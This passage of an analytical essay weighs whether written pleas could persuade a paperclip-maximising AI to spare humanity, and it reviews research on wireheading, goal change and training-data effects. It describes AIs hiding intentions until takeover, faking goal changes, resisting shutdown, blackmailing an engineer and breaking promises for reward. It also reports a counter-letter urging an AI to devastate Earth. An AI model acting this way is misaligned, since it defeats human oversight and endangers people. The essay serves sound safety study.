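Salib also warns that an exact copy would be a competitor to an AI that wants to maximise only the paperclips it makes itself. This warning doesn't apply to the usual paperclip maximiser, which counts every paperclip, whoever makes it. Salib accepts in a footnote that two AIs would have perfectly matching goals if each got credit for all the paperclips in the universe. Copies would pose little danger to a maximiser that knew its own goal and could write it into another machine. They would be more dangerous to a real AI that had learned its goal in training and couldn't read it off its own code.

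Even then, the danger might only delay self-improvement. Salib expects AIs to notice the risk first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later learn to give a successor the right goals. Until then, they would prefer to wait. But if they learned to align successors before noticing the risk, they would improve themselves as soon as they could. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that an AI might eventually understand its own workings well enough to edit them, or design a successor that is much easier to understand. Either ability would probably end the wait.

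Gans accepts that his result no longer holds if an AI can improve itself directly and still keep its original goal. The AI can then use resources to gain power directly, and it takes everything whenever the earlier condition holds. He says his paper can't settle whether such self-improvement is possible. Salib thinks an AI that retrained itself might lose its goal, but concedes that running the same mind on faster hardware would carry relatively little risk of that. The AI might have to build a chip factory to get the hardware, which would give people a better chance of noticing.

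An AI might not need to improve itself at all. A reader in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively*, another LessWrong thread, expects an AI to be able to take over the world before it can build a stronger AI that shares its values. Gans's first assumption excludes this case, because his AI can't gain power without help. Another reader added that once AIs can improve themselves, their makers will have them do it anyway. An AI's fear of its successors would therefore protect humans only if the AI needed a successor to defeat them and nobody else built one.

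### Setting an example for the next machine

Turchin also uses this fear to argue that an AI should spare its makers to set a precedent for the machines it makes. He tells the AI that "your own future will cooperate with you if you cooperate with your past". In proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021), he compares this to a family in which parents care for children who go on to care for their own, and calls it a "multigenerational caring deal".

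In his message, Turchin also mentions *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a puzzle about a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver will rescue him only if he is going to pay when they reach town, but by then he will have no reason to. A traveller gets the lift if he can be relied on to pay and the driver can tell. In Turchin's comparison, the people who build an AI are the driver, and the AI's benevolence towards them is the payment. But people who build a paperclip maximiser by mistake have created it without finding out whether it will be benevolent in return.

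The precedent is more promising, because the AI hasn't yet received what it would be paying for. Suppose it would leave humans a small share of everything it ends up controlling. Let *d* be the chance that a successor with other goals displaces it, and *r* the chance that this successor would then leave it the same share, but only because it had treated humans that way. If the AI values resources linearly, setting the example pays when

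*dr* > 1 − *d*

The left side is the chance that the AI receives the share, and the right side is the chance that it stays in control and has to give the share to humans. Turchin estimates that benevolence would take less than 0.1% of the AI's resources, but the size of the share cancels out. If *d* is 10%, setting the example can't be worthwhile even if the successor is certain to follow it. If *d* is 90%, it is worthwhile when *r* is more than one in nine. A maximiser that gambled on a very unreliable successor would therefore have more reason to set a precedent than a cautious maximiser would.

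The AI would also need a reason to expect its successor to follow the precedent. If it could design a successor that reliably spared its maker, it could probably design one that made paperclips, and then it wouldn't need to be spared. A successor it couldn't control would decide for itself whether to spare its maker. Children often care for their parents out of love, but a machine that wanted only staples would spare its maker only if it expected to be displaced in turn. A machine that was secure against displacement would have no such reason. A successor strong enough to displace a superintelligence seems quite likely to be secure, in which case *r* is close to zero and the AI would gain almost nothing by sparing humans.

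## Arguments that the agent has mistaken or should change its goal

People who plead with a future AI mostly accept its goal and argue about how to serve it. They could instead tell a paperclip-making agent that it may not actually want paperclips, that it could get a perfect score without making any, or that it would end up with more paperclips if it also wanted something else. These arguments all appeal to what the agent cares about. The claim that paperclips aren't worth wanting, by contrast, is a moral one, and philosophers disagree about whether a very intelligent agent would have to act on it.

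### An agent that doesn't know what it wants

The imagined maximiser knows its goal because the example stipulates it. A real AI may learn a different goal from the one its training rewarded, as Salib warned, and may not know which goal it learned. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that when an AI is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for what it does, its reasons for acting remain largely unknown, since many different goals can produce the same behaviour. An AI rewarded for packing boxes of paperclips would do the same work whether it wanted paperclips, full boxes or the manager's approval.

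Suppose the AI is 99% sure that it wants paperclips and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 1,000 other goals, one of which is human welfare. The chance that it really wants human welfare is then one in 100,000. If killing everyone would ruin that goal completely, the doubt would justify giving up as much as one part in 100,000 of everything to spare humans. That is 10,000 times the earlier figure of one part in a billion for sparing them, so even a faint doubt seems to be enough.

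But this calculation assumes that ruining human welfare would be as bad by one goal as losing every paperclip would be by another, and nothing establishes how to compare the two. It also leaves out the other 999 goals. One of them might be a world without people, which sparing humans would defeat as completely as killing them would defeat the goal of human welfare, so the two would cancel out. Most of the rest, such as making staples, would give the AI the same reason to use humanity's atoms that making paperclips does.

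The agent's doubt about its goal favours humans only if that goal is more likely to be protecting them than removing them. It probably is, because people choose what to reward and seldom reward an AI for removing people. But a goal that involves humans can still be bad for them. For example, an AI that wanted approval might keep a few thousand people drugged so that they smile.

Living people could also tell the AI what they had meant to reward, but this would be evidence about their wishes rather than its goal. An AI that learned its makers had wanted it to make staples would have no more reason to switch to staples than a musician has to change careers because their parents wanted them to be a doctor. The AI would learn more about its own goal by examining its workings.

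An AI has more use for people if its settled goal is to collect whatever they want collected, at least until it has learned what that is. But designers who try to build such an AI might get something else. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical agent that is supposed to learn whether to gather rocks or diamonds, but finds that it can get more reward by rewriting its own reward function and avoiding correction. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) give a related warning about agents whose later learning will overwrite their current goal. If such an agent wants rocks today and expects people to make it want diamonds next week, it expects to lose most of the rocks it could otherwise collect. It therefore has a reason to stop learning, and telling it that it may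 be mistaken only warns it that a correction is coming.

### A perfect score without any paperclips

Someone could suggest that the AI leave the Earth alone and instead write an enormous number into the memory that records its success. Researchers call this *wireheading*. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as manipulating the process that measures success, as opposed to exploiting a measure that works as designed but doesn't accurately represent the task.

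Everitt and colleagues prove which agents would accept the suggestion. In their example, an AI plays chess by typing moves into a text interface, and its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, gives it between 0 and 1 at each step. It finds a bug that lets it replace this rule with one that always returns 1. Let *γ*, a number below 1, be the fraction of its value that a point keeps for each step of delay. An agent that judges each future moment by whatever rule it will have by then expects

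1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1/(1 − *γ*)

which is the highest possible total, so it uses the bug. Everitt and colleagues call this agent hedonistic. An agent that judges the future by its present rule predicts that its later self would stop caring about chess and lose, so it leaves the rule alone.

A paperclip maximiser is an agent of the second kind. If it can either make 1,000 paperclips or set its paperclip counter to a trillion, it will make the paperclips, because they are all it cares about when it chooses and changing the counter produces none. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* similarly recommends judging options by what one cares about now, such as one's health and relationships.

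The proof covers changes to the scoring rule but not to the evidence, so the chess player might still alter the board program to report false wins. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) addresses this gap, arguing that an agent has a strong reason to delude itself if it wants the largest possible reward signal, but none if its goal concerns the state of the world. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, conclude that an AI that wireheads never had the goal people thought it had. A paperclip maker that wireheads, for example, wanted a high number and made paperclips as one way to get it.

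An AI that wants only a high reward number has no reason to turn humans into wire, but it does want the number to stay high. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* studies agents with a "delusion box" that lets them control their own inputs. Under reasonable assumptions, the reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such an AI would expect people to shut it down if they caught it tampering, so it would hide its intentions until it could take over and then protect its reward forever. Researchers writing in The Decoder about their own paper conclude that a sufficiently advanced reward-seeking agent would probably be incompatible with human survival.

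Whether the agent attacks depends largely on its patience. Suppose it gets the same maximum reward every year, and each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that humans switch it off. Without humans, its yearly chance of a fatal accident is one in a billion. A perfectly patient agent can expect about a million years of reward alongside humans and a billion years without them, so it attacks if its chance of winning is above one in a thousand. If it discounts the future by 5% a year, removing humans raises its expected total reward by only one part in 50,000, so it attacks only if its chance of losing is below one in 50,000. People might live safely beside the impatient agent for a long time if they left its reward counter alone. A letter urging it to take its reward now might also do some good.

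### When an agent gains by wanting something else

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström suggest that an AI that wants paperclips might end up with more of them by changing its goal. An AI should do this only if it expects the change to serve its old goal better. That will usually require other agents whose behaviour matters to that goal and who can at least partly see what the AI wants.

An AI might not always do as well by pretending to change its goal as by really changing it. Miller and colleagues describe a villain who can scan minds and will destroy everything the victim values unless the victim really changes. In Häggström's version (2021), from *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems can read a paperclip maximiser's code and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, the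 stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser obeys, unless it follows a decision theory that refuses threats. Humans gain from such an ultimatum only if whoever issues it wants them alive.

An AI could also change its goal to protect itself from blackmail, by adding a large penalty for giving in and letting everyone see the change. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent that claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless a paperclip maximiser hands over a tiny amount of resources. The maximiser would comply even if it thought the threat had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being real. To avoid this, it might stop caring about such unlikely harms, or start to enjoy taking revenge on anyone who makes such threats. Neither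 change helps humanity. The first would make the AI ignore letters that warn of a faint chance of punishment, and the second would give it a reason to kill the people who wrote them.

The paper's opening story contains a reason to spare humans. A paperclip maximiser of roughly human intelligence learns that its programmers may switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but its future self would break the promise once it was safe, and they would probably realise this. It considers faking a change of goal but decides the risk of discovery is too high. It therefore rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes, and later adds the flourishing of humanity. As a result, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes able to.

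People could ask for much less than an equal weight. Let *c* be the share of its future paperclips that the AI gives up by really changing, *q* the chance that inspectors catch a fake change, and *f* the chance that they wrongly reject a real one. If they switch off any AI they reject, a real change yields more paperclips than a fake one when

(1 − *f*)(1 − *c*) > 1 − *q*

If *f* is zero and the AI has to give up two-thirds of its paperclips, *q* must be above two-thirds. If it has to give up only a billionth, *q* must exceed *f* by about one in a billion, so inspectors who could tell real changes from fake ones only slightly better than chance would be enough.

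This instrumental appeal seems sound, but it works only while people can still switch the AI off, and only if the AI can rewrite its goal precisely and has no better option, such as escaping. Miller and colleagues add that the AI might hide a program that later restores its old goal, which inspectors could easily miss. They expect an AI that quickly becomes the most powerful agent to keep its goal.

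Even a real change of goal might not last. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. A stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war, and the allies agree to hate paperclips too, because peace will produce so many more thumbtacks. An AI could bargain away its concern for humans in the same way. As a safeguard, Miller and colleagues suggest that the AI accept a new goal only if the change is an improvement by every goal it has ever had.

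### Would a clever enough agent question its goal?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, philosophers at Eindhoven, argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the usual story of a murderous superintelligence relies on two different ideas of intelligence. In their view, an AI would need general intelligence, like a human's but greater, to escape human control. But the orthogonality thesis, that almost any intelligence can go with almost any goal, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. They argue that because humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, a generally superintelligent AI should be able to do the same.

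Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI expect it to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances, but not to conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this arbitrary. They see no reason why a program that can look beyond the board and realise that it needs electricity couldn't also consider whether winning is worthwhile. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle.

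Müller and Cannon give the example of a general who gives up a battle to win the war, but winning the war was the general's goal all along. They also mention an adult who lets a child win at chess, but that adult already cares about the child's enjoyment. Neither person reasons their way out of their only final goal. The examples better fit an AI with several goals, which would have to decide which matters most and might drop one.

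Häggström replies that an agent may be able to consider a claim without being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe it. It could also consider whether killing everyone is bad. If "bad" means winning fewer games of Go, it would conclude that killing everyone is not bad. A paperclip maximiser that wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal needs a standard for "better", and its only standard is the number of paperclips.

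The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't rise above that standard. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". His answer is partly a matter of definition, but the distinction matters in practice because moral argument could persuade an AI with the longer goal. Until someone tried, that AI might behave exactly like an ordinary maximiser.

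Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), separates moral understanding from moral motivation. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and still want only to make paperclips. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to moral considerations may be connected to learning to respond to evidence, so that a highly intelligent AI would tend to learn both. Dung answers that this would give the AI an ability without making it care about morality. Reinforcement learning offers some support for his answer, because researchers can train a system to pursue almost any reward. Some game-playing AIs, for example, have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing properly. Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce the much broader abilities of a superintelligence.

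### Where a claim about moral truth begins

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways greater intelligence might improve an AI's behaviour. The AI might find good behaviour useful, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. An instrumental appeal relies only on the first. Müller and Cannon's claim that some goals are better than others goes further, because it requires a standard that holds whatever the agent wants.

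Häggström thinks such a standard would change a maximiser's behaviour only if three contested views were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. But he concedes that if all three views were true, his answer to Lindenfors would fail, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable goal of making paperclips. Arguments against orthogonality can also depend on moral realism, the view that objective moral truths exist. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* gives that view about 85% odds and accepts that its argument fails without it.

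Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of the philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favoured internalism, which in its strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. Dung argues that even strong internalism would not protect anyone. A strong internalist would say that a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but feels no urge to follow it isn't making genuine moral judgements. The internalist would say the same of an AI that said "killing is wrong" while turning people into paperclips, but the AI would still kill them.

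Even an AI that acted on moral truth might not spare humans. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of what would follow if pleasure were all that mattered. A superintelligence acting on that truth would rearrange matter to produce the most pleasure per kilogram and second, and it would kill everyone because human brains produce pleasure very inefficiently. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humanity kept the Milky Way and the AI converted the other hundred billion or so galaxies. The AI's designers would have to build in that exception, because an AI that cared only about pleasure would count a spared galaxy as a loss.

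## Whether a written plea could change what an AI does

Even if one of the arguments for sparing humans is sound, a letter containing it can save people only if it changes what the AI does. A superintelligence would probably have found a sound argument already, and it would recognize the flaw in an unsound one, so the letter seems to make no difference either way.

A critic of Turchin's message pointed out that it can work only if its argument is correct, an AI clever enough to wipe out humanity has missed that argument, and the AI then recognises that it is correct. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the argument is correct, a 5% chance that such an AI would have missed it, and a 20% chance that it would read the message in time and accept it. The message then has a 0.1% chance of working. The critic's own estimate was zero, to the nearest percent, while a defender of such messages put the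 chance at between 1% and 10%. Neither explained how they got their figures.

The dilemma is weaker where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, recovering two large prime numbers from their product can take an enormous amount of work, but checking them takes one quick multiplication, so even a very capable reader might benefit from being told the answer. Few of the arguments in the letters are like this. An AI that reads that aliens might punish it still has to estimate how likely that is, which is the hard part.

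### A reader that is still learning

Turchin wrote his message for a young AI, which might soon have to make choices it can't reverse. For example, it might have to decide whether to improve itself so fast that people notice, which could force it to attack them. If the AI is ready to attack on day 10 but wouldn't find the right argument for sparing humans on its own until day 30, a message it reads on day 5 could save everyone. The message is redundant if the AI would find the argument by day 8 anyway.

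This is a fair answer to the dilemma, but it applies only in the narrow case where an AI is capable enough to start something irreversible and still misses an argument that people have already published. An AI that reasons poorly enough to miss good arguments may also accept bad ones, including bad arguments for killing everyone. If the letter's argument is unsound, the AI will probably recognize this as it improves. The letter would then only delay the AI, though people could use that time to notice the danger and switch it off.

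### Evidence from people who want to live

Readers also objected that whoever writes such a letter wants to survive, and would argue that sparing humans is useful whether or not it is. Suppose the AI initially puts the chance that a good reason to spare humans exists at 1%. It thinks there is a 99% chance that people would write letters if there is a good reason, and a 98% chance if there isn't. When it finds a letter, its estimate rises from 1% to 1.01%.

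The AI can still check the argument itself. A defender of the message replied that a strong interest in one outcome may even help a writer find powerful arguments. That seems right, but it also means that a search that finds very little is some evidence that no strong argument exists. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 2% chance that a strong reason to spare humans exists, and a 50% chance that people who had searched for years would have found it if it did. A letter full of long shots then lowers its 2% estimate to about 1%.

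The same defender thought that some appeals don't depend on the writer's honesty, such as an offer to sell the AI ten paperclips in return for being spared. He took the seller's wish to live as evidence that the seller will keep the bargain, but it is better evidence that the seller will offer one. Once the AI has irreversibly spared him, the seller no longer needs to hand over the paperclips, so the AI would want them before sparing him.

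### Telling the AI something it could not work out

A promise can give a superintelligence information that an argument can't, because even a superintelligence couldn't be sure by thinking alone whether people had made it. In the 2023 appeal, the writers promise to treat any superintelligence kindly if they have power over it in a simulation and it has treated humanity with respect. They admit that they can't guarantee anyone else will do the same.

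A new fact also has to be important enough to change the decision. In Matolcsi's scheme, an AI that expects ten planets for passing a test spares humans if it thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that it is being tested. A promise that raised its estimate from 8% to 10% would therefore change its decision, but one that raised it from 2% to 4% would not. The AI might also have predicted that frightened people would make promises, so reading one would hardly change its estimate. A law that set resources aside for the reward would be stronger evidence than a letter, because it would be harder to fake and would bind more people.

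People could also change the facts without promising anything. One suggestion is to broadcast messages to aliens, much as a crime victim might shout the attacker's name out of a window. An expanding AI could never catch up with the radio signals. This would influence the AI only if it thought somebody might be listening, would care, and could do something about it.

### Letters as training data

A letter might also influence an AI without persuading it of anything. Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text, a stage called *pretraining*, and then train it to behave as an assistant. Writing about AI in the pretraining text could shape how the model predicts an AI will behave, before the model has any settled goals. The 2023 appeal invited readers to share copies for this purpose. One reader thought that arguing with a finished superintelligence would be too late,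 but that such posts had a small chance of affecting how one turned out.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the writing about AI in a model's training text changes what the model does. The study compared four versions of a small language model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Each version was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary web text with about 1% invented documents added. These documents showed AIs behaving badly when the stakes were high for one version, and behaving well for the other.

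The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them harmful. The harmful action always had some practical appeal, such as helping the AI avoid shutdown or gain resources. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503.

| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices, situations the documents covered | Harmful choices, other situations |
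|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and they also helped in situations that the documents hadn't covered. The benefit lasted through further training. After all four models were given the same assistant training and told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model that had read extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may remove bad behaviour more easily when a model is already familiar with it.

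These models were far behind the best systems of the time, and choosing between two written options is much easier than acting well over a long task. The researchers didn't have the resources to repeat the training from different random starting points, and they didn't use the kind of reinforcement learning that leading companies now use. Still, the good examples had a large effect, and the comparison between otherwise similar models makes that effect hard to explain away.

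This experiment gives little support to the idea that a single letter could change what an AI does. The invented documents totaled 5.5 billion tokens, a million times the length of a 5,500-token letter (roughly 4,000 words). Adding documents only at the very end of pretraining worked nearly as well, but that still took 500 million tokens, equal to about 90,000 copies of the letter.

The good examples also differed from a plea in that they showed AIs doing the right thing in difficult situations, often after considering something worse. A plea to a paperclip maximiser portrays its reader as an AI that needs a selfish reason not to kill everyone, which is a poor example to give models if they learn to behave like the AIs they read about. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) similarly notes that future systems may model themselves on discussions of superintelligence, which focus heavily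 on AIs that turn against people.

### Teaching reasons instead of offering them

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has used similar documents on more capable systems. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe a test in which a model acting for a fictional company can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at making the models harmless.

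The researchers also compared training on examples of good behaviour with and without good explanations. When they trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down a chance to do something unethical, its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the responses reasoned more actively about ethics and values.

Kutasov and colleagues found that writing can help produce an AI that wouldn't need a plea. This doesn't show that a plea would persuade an AI like the one the letters address, which has already settled on paperclips and will keep that goal. The explanations in the study were moral ones, and the training changed how the model responded to them. The researchers warn that these methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat for reward if its training encouraged that, and that their tests can't rule out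 harmful behaviour in other situations.

Documents may also do little without examples of the behaviour they describe. In another experiment, Anthropic taught two models a written specification of how to behave and then trained them on conversations that complied with it. On tests like the blackmail scenario, one model's rate of misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% and the other's from 54% to 7%. Using only the documents or only the conversations was far less effective. Someone who posts a letter online supplies only a document and has no say in the rest of the training.

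### Changing a model's beliefs about its reward

An instrumental appeal tries to change an agent's beliefs but not its goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports an experiment close to this. The experiment involved a *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. A model whose goal is a high score and a model whose goal is to do what its developers intended behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers created a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developers intended.

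Researchers worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a world in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both sets described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on it.

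Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, which it needed to finish a coding task.

| Version of the model | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference in beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early version and about 68 for the late one. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, and in tests of harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks. When the grader's taste conflicted with someone else's, later versions sided more with the grader. When the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, the results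 changed much less over training.

The late version behaved as Hume would have expected. The researchers changed its beliefs about how to achieve its goal, but not the goal itself, and it went from nearly always breaking its promise to nearly always keeping it. This is some of the best evidence that changing an AI's beliefs about what serves its goals can change how it treats people. But the improvement is fragile, as the model kept its word because it thought honesty would score well. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that pleases its grader only to protect some other aim has no reason to continue once the grader no longer has power over it.

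But the researchers changed these beliefs by training rather than by stating them in a prompt. They explain that the beliefs were false and often implausible, so the model would probably have rejected them in a prompt. It might also have recognised the prompt as a test and done whatever it thought the testers wanted. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 reads about a conflict between its grader and its users, decides that this is a test, and sides with the users for that reason. A plea has the same weakness, because it also presents a surprising claim to a suspicious reader. People who could train the belief into an AI instead could also try to train in a better goal.

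The results come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The models didn't always recall what the documents had taught them, and the extra training might have changed more than their beliefs. The researchers guess that this training made honesty more prominent generally, since both copies of the early version broke their promise much less often than before.

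### What present models respond to

A plea can change the facts that bear on a decision, or only stress how much is at stake. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested both kinds of change on ten AI models. They built seven realistic office tasks, each with an approved method and a shortcut, such as taking computing credits from another team without the finance department's permission. They ran each task three times per model under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 trials in total.

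The models took the shortcut in 86 trials, or 5.1%. Blocking the approved method, so that only the shortcut would finish the job, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical or that the stakes were existential had no comparable effect. This fits the idea that changing which actions work persuades a model more than describing the stakes dramatically. However, two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases. Most models mostly followed the rules even when that meant failing, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have taken the shortcut whenever it expected that to produce more paperclips.

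Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* bears on letters that tell the AI it may be in a simulation. Researchers asked Claude to judge, before acting, whether it was in a test. It misbehaved less when it said it was in a test than when it said the situation was real. A letter writer would want the simulation argument to improve an AI's behavior in the same way, but the finding also suggests that an AI might behave worse once it is confident that nobody is testing it.

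None of these experiments tests a plea on an indifferent optimiser, and a language model is a poor substitute for one because it has learned from human writing, in which people feel guilt, keep promises and give in to begging. If a plea changed what the model did, nobody could tell whether the argument about paperclips had worked or the model had responded as a person in a story would. Its training data also includes discussion of paperclip maximisers. One LessWrong commenter recalled that somebody gave an early AI agent the goal of making paperclips, and it switched to researching how to make AI safe. The commenter thought this happened because people on the internet mostly mention that goal as a warning.

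In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models long tasks that required them to keep several things in balance or avoid using up a renewable resource. The models often behaved sensibly, but sometimes they gradually slipped into maximising a single measure without limit. They resembled a maximiser in that respect, but this doesn't show that they had a lasting goal that an argument could appeal to.

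AI models may come to resemble goal-directed agents more closely. *Power-seeking agents will likely be developed* argues that present models still largely imitate the text they learned from, and that reinforcement learning on long tasks will turn them into agents that choose actions for their consequences. The o3 results fit this, since the behavior of later versions depended more on their predictions of what would score well. Such agents would be better for testing instrumental appeals, but also more dangerous to test.

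### How a plea could backfire

Some passages in the letters could read as threats. The 2023 appeal warns the AI that its makers may have hidden code inside it that will harm it if it attacks, and that it may be in a simulation that will end if it kills everyone. One reader showed the letter to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which replied that an AI might take some of the reasons as threats or blackmail. The reader asked for a version without them. An AI with a policy of refusing threats would ignore those passages. One that feared hidden code might look for it and remove it first.

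Anyone can also answer a plea with a letter arguing the opposite. The counter-letter calls the simulation argument "just religion, targeted at AI" and treats it as proof that humans are deceitful. It says an AI that gives in to the argument will certainly lose its freedom, while one that takes the risk might win it. It also suggests ruining the Earth's living environment so that surviving humans have nowhere to regroup and build a rival AI. If an AI followed that advice, humanity would be worse off than if nobody had written to it at all.

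Turchin tried to guard against rival letters. In a comment on the counter-letter, he wrote that his first version had declared all later messages to the AI invalid unless they came from him. He had endorsed the 2023 appeal, but he disowned the counter-letter. Another commenter compared his rule to Moses's instruction not to add to God's commands, which didn't prevent Christianity, Islam or Mormonism. An AI has no more reason to obey such a rule than to obey the rest of the letter.

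Training data poses a further hazard. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that presented a claim and also said it was false, and the models came to treat the claim as true. The same thing happened when the documents labelled the claim as fiction. Training on conversations marked as malicious could also lead models to copy the bad behaviour. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models learn more easily to represent a claim as true than to retain the warning attached to it.

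An AI trained on a letter that says "do not exterminate humanity" and then explains how an AI might do it could therefore learn the wrong lesson. But the experiments in *Negation Neglect* used extra training on selected documents, and it is unclear how far the effect extends to ordinary pretraining. A commenter on the paper asked for examples outside the laboratory, since models are trained on a great deal of fiction and should report many invented events as real if the effect also occurs in pretraining.

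A plea could persuade an AI to keep humans alive without giving it a reason to keep them happy, and listing everything humans could be useful for may give the AI ideas about how to use them. The 2023 appeal suggests that an AI without feelings should let humans live. The counter-letter, which recommends keeping only a few captives, answers that those captives could do whatever requires feelings, and that an AI that wanted to study dreams or hallucinations might need only a collection of living brains.
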